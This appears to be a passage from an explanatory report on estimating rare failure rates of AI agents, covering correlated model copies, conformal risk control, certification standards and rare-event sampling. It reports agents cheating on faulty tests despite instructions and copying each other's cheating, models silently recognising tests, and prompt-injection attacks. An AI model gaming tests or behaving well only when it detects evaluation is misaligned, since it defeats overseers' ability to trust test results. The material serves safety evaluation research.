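*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in using multiple versions of a program. Copies of a single AI model are even less independent than Knight and Leveson's students, because they share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If the randomness in their answers is switched off, identical copies given the same input all succeed or all fail, so two copies fail together as often as one fails alone, and voting achieves nothing. With randomness on, voting can remove chance errors, but an input that is hard for the model is hard for every copy.

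Developers can still use many copies to speed up testing, as long as each copy gets a different randomly drawn task. In real use, though, a change to a popular website, a software update or a particular date may trigger the same fault in every copy. A cap on each task does not limit the total loss from such a fault. If the bank caps payments at $10,000 per task and 10,000 copies go wrong on the same afternoon, the loss is up to $100 million.

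Failures can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agents' instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

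Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 such agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

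Those two percentages alone do not prove that agents copied each other. A problem on which cheating is easy would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours, which is Eckhardt and Lee's effect again. But in other experiments, Vaid changed only what an agent saw of its teammates' work. Adding one cheat labelled "accepted" to the team's record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. (The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and Vaid traced much of that difference to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted.)

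The effect was not universal. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid usually divided 84 runs into six runs on each of 14 problems. Claude's record gives an upper bound on its cheating rate in that setting of 3.5% if the runs are counted as 84 independent trials, and 19% if they are counted as 14.

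All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But in other work too, a failure rate measured on agents working alone need not hold for the same agents working together. In solo tests, no agent sees another agent cheat, so a cautious tester has to add to the upper bound on the failure rate the whole share of real use in which agents can see each other's work. Testing agents in groups would include those cases, but each group would then count as one trial. Twelve networks without an outbreak would give an upper bound of 22% on the chance of an outbreak in the next, however many thousands of agents took part.

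### Inputs that an opponent chooses

An attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail and then uses them. Suppose the agent fails on one input in a million. An attacker who finds that input can send it a thousand times, and the agent may fail every time. No fixed *w* allows for this, because the attacker decides how common the input will be.

The tester can still set a worst-case limit on the failure rate by assuming every attack succeeds and adding the attackers' share of use to the bound. If attackers send 1,000 of the 10 million tasks, that adds 1 in 10,000. That is a small addition when a failure costs a refund, but the limit is useless for an irreversible disaster, since one successful attack is enough to cause it.

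Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This result is good evidence about attackers like those in the benchmark. But real attackers can study the new model and change their methods, and testers cannot randomly sample attacks that have not been invented yet.

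### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only in tests, clean results don't show how it will behave in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness* summarises figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, they found signs that it was considering whether it was in a test. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of individual conversation turns. In another 6.5%, its activations showed awareness but its output did not, so someone who read only the output would have missed most of the recognition. A further 9.4% of turns were unclear.

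Later cards describe the same pattern. Anthropic calls the rates for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the Fable 5 card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader showed hidden awareness of being graded.

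OpenAI has used a separate model to read its models' written reasoning and flag thoughts about grading or monitoring. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, argues that GPT-6 Astra may recognise tests without writing it down, which this method would miss. The post offers only indirect evidence, but Anthropic's figures show that silent recognition does occur in other models. OpenAI says in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

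A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects in Sonnet 5, and Digital Applied says that recognising a test changed how Fable 5 presented its work rather than the code it wrote. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

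In the simplest case, a correction is possible. Suppose the agent always behaves well in the share *d* of tests that it recognises, and behaves normally in the rest. Only the rest are informative, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − *d*)*n*)

If *d* is 29%, the bound after 3,000 clean tests rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 710, which is tolerable. If *d* is 90%, the bound rises to 1 in 100.

This formula assumes that the agent is no more likely to recognise the dangerous tests than the harmless ones, but the blackmail and murder scenarios suggest that it is. Anthropic saw many clear cases of Claude Haiku 4.5 saying that it was in a test in all three scenarios. Because the variants were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised other tests in the suite without saying so. Catastrophes are hard to stage convincingly, so *d* may be close to 100% for the failures that matter most.

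When *d* reaches 100%, more tests of the same kind provide no evidence about the failure rate in real use. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass a million of them whether that rate is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, so the passes give no reason to prefer either figure. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as tasks the agent cannot tell from real ones, its internal activations or its record in actual use.

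### Correcting the agent's bound

A tester who knows enough about the 3,000 tasks can apply several of these corrections together. Suppose the tasks were five variations on each of 600 scenarios, some scenarios are twice as common in real use as in the tests, the agent recognised 29% of the scenarios as tests, and 0.1% of real tasks are of a kind nobody tested:

| Correction, added to those above it | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
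|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Count scenarios instead of tasks | 1 in 200 |
| Allow for scenarios twice as common in use | 1 in 100 |
| Remove the recognised scenarios | 1 in 71 |
| Add the untested share | 1 in 66 |

These ordinary flaws make the bound 15 times weaker, even though no test failed. The tester can count the scenarios exactly and estimate the next figure and the last from a sample of real tasks. The 29% is less certain because it depends on how well researchers can interpret the model's activations. Errors in any of these estimates lower the confidence below 95%.

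Testers cannot usefully correct for other violations, because they have no sample from which to estimate them. These include conditions that arise after the test, attacks that nobody has invented yet, common-cause failures too rare to appear in a feasible test, and test recognition that is strongest in the most dangerous situations. Developers then have to rely on judgement. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

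## Guarantees from calibrated machine-learning methods

A developer whose agent fails too often can make it more cautious, for instance by having it refer risky tasks to a person. Some machine-learning methods use labelled examples to decide how cautious the system should be, and provide a mathematical guarantee for the result. These guarantees hold for any model, however opaque, which makes them attractive to developers of language models. But the number of labelled examples limits how rare a failure the guarantees can cover.

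### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Suppose the agent gives each task a risk score, and a caution setting λ determines which scores are high enough to send the task to a person. Raising λ sends more tasks to a person and leaves the agent fewer chances to fail. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing λ from a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples reserved for this purpose. Here each label records whether the agent would have failed if it had handled the task alone.

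The rule assumes that the examples and the next real task are exchangeable, that no loss exceeds a known cap *B*, and that more caution never increases the loss on any task. It has four steps:

1. For each setting, add up the losses on the *n* calibration examples.
2. Add *B*, as if one further example had produced the worst possible loss.
3. Divide by *n* + 1.
4. Use the least cautious setting at which the result is no higher than the target α.

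Suppose each failure counts as a loss of 1, and an owner has 999 examples and a target of 1%. The owner looks for the least cautious setting at which the agent fails on at most nine examples, because nine failures plus the imaginary one, divided by 1,000, is exactly 1%. The method then guarantees that the expected loss on the next real task is at most 1%.

The proof treats the 999 examples and the next task as one list of 1,000. Suppose the owner knew all 1,000 results and chose a setting that kept the average loss over the list to at most 1%. Every order of the list is equally likely, so the expected loss on the next task would also be at most 1%. In practice, the owner can't see that task's result and assumes the worst, which leads to a setting at least as cautious. More caution never increases a loss, so the expected loss on the next task is still at most 1%.

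The method also tends to relax the agent's caution until the expected failure rate is close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1) if the examples are i.i.d., losses are never negative and losses are unlikely to jump at any particular setting. With 4,000 examples and a target of 1%, the agent's expected failure rate is therefore between 0.95% and 1%. An owner should only set a target that would be acceptable if the agent really failed that often.

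More caution can do harm. A monitor that halts an agent halfway through a database repair may leave the database worse off than if it had let the repair finish. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if losses can rise with caution, the rule's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest one at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss, which is less conservative but has a guarantee only in the limit of very large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives the guarantee from stability, which roughly means that one extra example has little effect on the choice of setting.

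### The smallest possible target

Step 2 puts a floor under the target. Even if no calibration example produced a loss, the result of step 3 would be *B*/(*n* + 1), so a setting can qualify only if

α ≥ *B*/(*n* + 1)

If each failure counts as a loss of 1, a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled examples, and with exactly that many, the agent must not fail on any of them. The 3,000 clean tasks from the original test would support a target of 1 in 3,001. If losses are measured in dollars and capped at $1 billion, limiting the expected loss to $1 per task requires about a billion examples.

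If each failure counts as 1, this floor is 1/(*n* + 1), the same value Littlewood and Strigini calculate for a single future trial. The guarantee also covers only one future task at a time, so the risk still adds up over 10 million tasks.

When no setting qualifies, the rule falls back on the most cautious one. The theorem assumes that the loss at that setting never exceeds the target on any input. If the loss is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, any catastrophe puts it above the target, so the fallback must never allow one. If the fallback is to refer every task to a person, that person must never approve a catastrophic action. The method can therefore limit the risk of a catastrophe only if the owner already has some way of ruling it out.

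### Confidence in one calibrated setting

An owner normally calibrates once and then lives with the result, whereas conformal risk control makes a promise about the average over many possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp that the model missed and the target was 10%. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 1,000 images and testing on the other 781. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits came out above 10%. (Some of this spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

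*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee that, with a stated confidence, say 95%, the setting chosen using the calibration set has a true average loss below the target. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and it keeps only the settings for which the data reject that hypothesis. It doesn't require losses to fall as the settings become more cautious, and if no setting passes, it returns none.

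For a setting with no failures in the calibration set, this test reduces to the zero-failure calculation, so the rule of three applies again:

| Target failure rate | Examples needed for conformal risk control | Examples needed for Learn then Test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | 999,999 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 3 billion |

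Trying many settings requires the same kind of correction as testing for many harms. With 100 settings, the figures in the last column become about two and a half times as large. No correction is needed if the settings are tested in an order fixed beforehand, usually from the most cautious to the least, and testing stops at the first one that fails.

### Certifying one input at a time

Both methods so far give guarantees about an average over inputs, while randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a single input. It was designed to defend against attackers who fool a classifier by making small changes to an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a "smoothed" classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

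If the noise has standard deviation σ and the original classifier gives the top answer on at least a share *p* of noisy copies, then with two possible answers no change to the image smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. When *p* is 99%, for example, *R* is 2.33σ. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

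Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the rule of three puts *p* above 99.7% with 95% confidence, and *R* is about 2.7σ. A million copies that all agree would raise *R* only to about 4.5σ. The i.i.d. assumption is safe here because the tester generates the noise on a computer.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length 0.5, and for 12% against changes of length 3. A change of length 1 could alter 100 pixels by about a tenth of their full range. This was an advance in 2019 because no other certified defence worked on images of that size.

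Certificates for language models cover small changes in comparison. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to detectors of harmful requests, where a change means substituting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The certificate for a detector based on GPT-4o covered an average of 2.02 substituted tokens. The certificate for one based on Llama-3-8B covered 6.41, in a setting where an attacker could alter only text added at the end. Rephrasing a whole request is well outside that range.

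The probability in each guarantee refers to something different:

| Method | What the probability ranges over | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The calibration set and the next input, drawn together | The expected loss on the next input is below the target |
| Learn then Test | The calibration set | The average loss over future inputs is below the target |
| Randomized smoothing | The noise added to one input | The answer to that input survives any small enough change |

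A smoothing certificate therefore doesn't show how often the system will receive inputs that smoothing can't certify. The first two methods have the opposite weakness of providing no information about any particular input.

### An average that hides a group

A guarantee on the average failure rate allows total failure on any group of inputs whose share of use is no larger than the target rate. Suppose one task in 1,000 is a transfer to a foreign bank, and the agent fails on every such transfer but succeeds on all other tasks. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so a guarantee at that level is true but does not protect customers who send money abroad.

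The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that this works for any groups fixed in advance, but each group needs about 1/α examples of its own, where α is the target rate. If a group makes up one task in 10,000 and the target is 1 in 1,000, an owner who samples tasks at random has to label about 10 million to find enough examples. Collecting examples from the group deliberately takes much less labeling, but the owner has to know that the group matters.

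Guarantees for groups of inputs cannot be usefully narrowed to single inputs. The textbook proves this for conformal prediction, an older relative of conformal risk control that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. If inputs never exactly repeat, any procedure that guarantees 90% reliability for every individual input has to include each possible answer in its set at least 90% of the time, right or wrong, even when the real data are well behaved. The proof resembles the one about systems A and B and their average losses. It adds a tiny chance of one particular input with one particular answer, too rare to show up in the calibration set. The procedure has to allow for that answer because the guarantee must hold there too.

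Another version of the method, which groups examples by the true outcome, looks more promising for rare catastrophes. A developer could calibrate a monitor so that it flags 99% of catastrophic actions. That takes at least 99 examples of such actions, and with fewer the monitor has to flag everything. The number of examples needed depends on the share of catastrophes the monitor may miss, not on how rare they are. If the agent attempts something catastrophic in one task in 10,000, such a monitor would miss a catastrophic action in about one task in a million.

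That calculation still needs separate evidence for the 1 in 10,000. The 99 examples also have to be exchangeable with real catastrophes, and if no such catastrophe has ever happened, developers would have to stage the examples. If they calibrate a monitor on crude staged thefts and a real theft is subtle, the guarantee would not apply and the monitor may miss the theft.

### What recent tests could certify

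In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tried to certify six open models on eight datasets. The models extracted names or data fields from text, answered factual questions and classified inputs. Kotte released only outputs whose confidence score passed a threshold, and aimed to show with 90% confidence that the average loss on those outputs was below a target between 5% and 20%. The study covered 716 configurations, each a combination of a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target.

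The simplest statistical bound certified 51 configurations, and the two tighter ones certified 72 and 80, so even the best bound certified only 11% of configurations. When Kotte checked the certified configurations on held-out data, all of them met their targets. Over five repetitions with different random splits, each bound had one miss, out of 261 certificates for the simplest bound and 361 and 409 for the tighter ones, which is well within the 10% that the method allows.

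Kotte explains the refusals with a simple argument. Let μ be the model's average loss if it answers everything, and let it answer a share *q* of inputs with an average loss of at most α. The inputs it withholds have a loss of at most 1 each, so μ ≤ α*q* + (1 − *q*). Rearranging gives the smallest share it must withhold:

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

One large model had an average loss of 24% when extracting names, so it would have had to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target. A small model with an average loss of 42% would have had to withhold 35.6%. On one set of factual questions, where the average loss was about 80%, Kotte could not certify anything even with a 20% target.

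When failures are rare, the same formula requires much less withholding. An agent that fails on 1 task in 1,000 could meet a target of one in a million by withholding only about 1 task in 1,000, if its score picked out exactly the right ones. In Kotte's study, the best general-purpose score reached at most 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of bad outputs below good ones, and several scores were near 0.5. The owner would also need a million labelled examples. The strictest target in Kotte's study was 5%, which is 50,000 times one in a million.

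*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar result with less data. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions from two tests and stated how confident they were. Shen used 200 calibration questions per test to look for a level of stated confidence above which the error rate was below 20%, according to a Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 pairs of model and test qualified, and none did when the limit was 10%.

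The best of the models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, was wrong in only 8.1% of the answers it gave on school science questions. It still didn't qualify at the 10% error limit, because 200 questions are too few to show that its true error rate is below 10%. With 16 errors in 200, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 12%, before any correction for choosing among several thresholds.

Shen also applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All five models Shen tried missed the 20% target, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was wrong on about half the questions it answered. Of the two models that had qualified on the science questions, one missed by 1.3 points and the other by 10.8.

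Kotte found much the same when moving thresholds between datasets, where 14 of 16 transfers missed their target. Adjusting the threshold after each observed result didn't help in those cases, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually. Another method stayed within the target on all 16 by withholding outputs it couldn't certify, but it must be given the correct answer for every input, including those whose outputs it withheld. Kotte proves that no method can give such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it receives feedback only on the outputs it releases.

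Feedback methods correct themselves after something goes wrong, so if the first failure is the catastrophe, the correction comes too late. People or a simulator could safely supply the missing feedback by working out what each withheld action would have done, but the guarantee would then depend on their being right.

### When another model measures the harm

Because labels are expensive, some methods use a second AI model to label text as harmful or safe. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model, which estimates the probability that text is safe. While a language model writes, the guardrail scores each completed claim, and the system goes back and rewrites claims that look unsafe. *C-SafeGen* then applies the statistics of *Learn then Test* to certify settings of this process at a risk of 0.10. On AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, the risk stayed below that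 level for every certified setting.

But the risk here is one minus the guardrail's own probability that the response is safe. If the guardrail misclassifies a dangerous answer as harmless, the certificate also counts it as harmless. The rewriting makes this worse because it replaces text until the guardrail accepts it, so the final text will include any harmful content the guardrail can't detect.

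Kang and colleagues also word their theorem as if it limited the risk of each response, but their proof follows *Learn then Test*, which limits only the average risk. An average of 0.10 could mean that one response in ten is scored as certainly unsafe. Even if the responses to all 520 AdvBench prompts had been scored as safe, they could not have supported a limit on the average risk below about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

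*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) depends on a judge in the same way. It uses conformal risk control to decide when a cheap or eager model may act and when it must consult a more careful "guardian", which can be another model or a human expert. Calibration needs only a few hundred examples, which is convenient for everyday trade-offs between cost and accuracy. With 400 examples, though, the lowest bound it can guarantee on the expected loss is about 1 in 400, and that loss is calculated from the guardian's scores.

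Judges vary widely in how many failures they miss. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 checked plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A guarantee based on those verdicts would have counted the 38 as successes. Samani and Atkeson conclude that an independently verified mechanism can prevent a system from acting on errors that matter even when rare. A conventional program could check each block plan against the rules, but no such program exists for most harmful text.

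### Controlling the worst losses

An owner who worries about large losses may prefer to control conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst few percent of losses. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal risk control to this measure. For the worst 5%, the method sets a level *t* and replaces each loss with *t* plus 20 times any excess over *t*. The average of these transformed losses is never below the conditional value-at-risk, so keeping the average below a target keeps the conditional value-at-risk below it too.

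The method still assumes exchangeable data and a known cap *B* on the loss. Losses must still move in one direction as the setting changes, although for conditional value-at-risk the direction may differ between examples. The factor of 20 also applies to the smallest possible target, which is 20*B*/(*N* + 1) for *N* calibration examples, even if none of them produced a loss. A target of a millionth of the cap for the mean of the worst 5% of losses would therefore require about 20 million examples.

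*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does not assume exchangeability. Its algorithm adjusts its setting after every use, and its guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the losses, as long as they stay within known limits. After *T* uses, the conditional value-at-risk of the losses that actually occurred exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √*T*. For the worst 5% of losses, measured as a share of the maximum possible loss, the constant in the proof is above 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out for the first 10,000 uses.

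A limit on the average loss across the worst 5% of tasks can also be met despite thousands of disasters. Suppose the limit is 1% of the cap and there are 10 million tasks. The worst 5% are 500,000 tasks, and their average loss would be 1% of the cap if 5,000 of them each lost the full amount and the rest lost nothing. Controlling the total is useful for a portfolio of investments or a stream of rude comments, two kinds of problem that Chen and colleagues test, but not for a loss that ends the operation.

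### What certification bodies accept

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, developers follow a process of written requirements, reviews and tests that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become more severe. They don't assign the finished program a probability of failure, and aviation authorities have never relied on failure statistics alone for software. Machine learning fits this process poorly because engineers can't trace each requirement to particular parts of a trained network.

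In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which proposed a process called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and document and verify the training. The report also examined generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its development data. In its 2024 guidance for machine-learning applications that assist people or work alongside them, EASA asks applicants to quantify such bounds.

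The simplest generalization bound shows why this is hard. If a model's description takes *k* bits, then with 95% confidence its true error rate exceeds its error rate on *n* independent training examples by at most

√((*k* ln 2 + ln 20)/(2*n*))

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has a *k* of 32 million. With 10 million training images, the formula gives a margin of 105%, which is too wide to limit the failure rate. Reducing the margin to 1 in 1,000 would take about 11 trillion images. Researchers have found tighter bounds for particular kinds of network, and a developer can avoid the problem by testing the finished model on fresh data. But no bound that holds for every distribution can be lower than about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so none of these methods can establish a failure rate near one in a billion per flight hour with a realistic amount of data.

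A manufacturer therefore has to rely mostly on the aircraft's design to make the safety case for a catastrophic failure condition, for example by giving the network a role in which its errors alone can't cause a crash. The generalization bound can support a much weaker claim about the network as one component. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, the first step towards turning its guidance into formal rules.

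SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards that aviation authorities recognise, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025. It is a process standard for models that developers train and freeze before use, so it would not cover an agent that keeps learning in service.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Manufacturers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the whole vehicle, manage the data, test the component and keep monitoring it after release. They must also set out an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable.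 The specification sets no single failure rate for every AI component. Manufacturers can use test statistics as evidence in the argument and could include a conformal guarantee, but they would have to defend its assumptions about real driving separately.

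## Experiments that estimate failures too rare to observe directly

Kaur calculated that plain testing reveals little about failures rarer than about 1 in 100,000, because nobody can run enough trials. Researchers have tried to estimate rarer failure rates by making a failure artificially common, or by measuring how close a system comes to failing, and then calculating how often the real system would fail. With the same number of trials, these methods can estimate rates a hundred or more times lower than plain testing can. But each method relies on an extra assumption about the system. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be too low by a factor of 50 or more, and the data may give no sign of the error.

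### Importance sampling

Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a shared file on 1 task in 100,000. To measure that rate with a standard error of just under 10%, testers would have to run about 11 million tasks. Importance sampling is a shortcut. The testers build an altered version of the agent that deletes files far more often, run that version instead, and give each failure a weight:

weight = (probability that the real agent produces this output) / (probability that the altered agent produces it)

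The testers add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the number of runs. Suppose the altered agent deletes files on 1 task in 10 and is 10,000 times more likely than the real agent to produce each deletion. Every deletion then has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 runs the testers see about 100 deletions, with a total weight of 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 100,000, which is the real agent's deletion rate. The standard error is the same as before, with 11,000 times fewer runs.

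The method suits language models because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so anyone with full access to both versions can calculate the weights exactly. Formally, the method requires only that the altered version can produce every failure the real one can.

### Failures that the altered version does not make

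Suppose the real agent also leaks a customer's password on 9 tasks in 100,000, which brings its total failure rate to 1 in 10,000. If the altered agent deletes files but never leaks passwords, the testers will still see about 100 deletions and report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. Their margin of error will still be about 10%, because they calculate it from the deletions, and further runs would shrink it without correcting the estimate.

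Having the altered agent leak passwords very occasionally, say on 1 task in a million, hardly helps. The formal condition would hold, and the average over many repetitions of the experiment would be exactly right. But 999 out of 1,000 repetitions would contain no leak and give the same low figure. The remaining repetition would contain a single leak with a weight of 90, which would push the estimate up to about 9%, 900 times too high.

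### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the same five small models whose harmful answers had become much more common with repeated sampling. They wanted to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request without drawing 10,000 answers every time. They built the altered versions of the models by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. They computed the vector by subtracting the average activations on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones.

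Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the altered model write less like the original, so the weights vary more widely. If steering makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely. To reduce this variation, Angell and colleagues mixed the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at every token, so that any answer the original could write remained possible. They also let the steered model write only the beginning of an answer and then switched back to the original, so the later tokens cancel out of the weight. They chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point in a trial on 10% of the requests.

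Estimates from 1,000 of the altered model's answers per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and it could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making things up, and it reduced the number of samples most where the fault was rarest.

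These comparisons can't confirm the smallest estimates. Ten thousand ordinary answers are too few to check a probability well below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. Even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, the 95% interval around the direct count runs from about half that rate to nearly twice it. The estimate for one request to the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which may be right, but nobody could sample enough answers to check it.

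A precise estimate for one request may not be much use, because rewording the request can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 1 in a million, but for the worst of its 25 rewordings it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, but ordinary sampling on the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner.

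The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Any mistakes the automated judge makes in deciding which answers are harmful also affect the method's estimates. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering, but they describe how to extend it to conversations with a simulated user.

### Running a safety fine-tune backwards

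Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further, to make some fault rarer. If it works, the fault becomes too rare to count, so they can't tell how well it worked. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the fine-tuning itself to estimate how rare the fault has become.

In their main example, an open model, Qwen3-8B, has to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens. The safe way takes the same time whatever the tokens are. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Samples of 2,000 outputs each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contain no failures, so they can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Finding out by direct counting took a few hundred thousand outputs.

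ALE has three steps. The first is to amplify the failure. At each token, the method compares the original model's log-probabilities with the fine-tuned model's and moves along the difference:

log *p*_α = log *p*_original + α(log *p*_original − log *p*_fine-tuned) + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Positive values go past the original in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so the failure that fine-tuning suppressed becomes common.

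Next, ALE finds a good value of α. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise linearly with α, then bends as the rate approaches 100%. ALE estimates where the linear stretch ends by measuring how much the altered model's outputs differ from the original's. This takes many outputs, but nobody has to label them as failures or successes.

Finally, the testers label one batch of 1,024 outputs at that value of α and use the share of failures as the failure rate there. They calculate the line's slope from the failures' token probabilities, because the slope of the log failure rate equals the average rate at which the failures' log-probabilities change with α. ALE then extends the line back to the original and fine-tuned models to estimate their failure rates.

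In the main example, the batch was at α = 4.5 and contained 124 failures, or 12%. Suppose, for illustration, that the failure rate falls fivefold with each unit of α. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so its rate would be about 7,000 times lower, or 1 in 58,000. The effect of an error in the slope grows with that distance. If the estimated slope were 10% too steep, the estimated failure rate would be 2.4 times too low.

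Reichherzer and colleagues checked ALE against direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rates in 37 cases, each time using about 1,000 labelled outputs plus the unlabelled scan. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a fine-tune that cut failures a hundredfold from one that had no effect, but not to check a safety target closely.

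They also applied importance sampling to the same batches. On one-line expressions, where the failure takes a single form, reweighting worked well. The most accurate version, which used extra labels to choose how far to amplify, had a typical error of 19%, compared with 36% for ALE, but needed about four times as many labels. On whole functions, where failures take several forms, the results varied much more. The estimates in this selection of cases are multiples of the directly counted rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1:

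| Directly counted failures per 100,000 | Share of those failures also seen in the amplified batch | ALE estimate | Importance sampling on the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

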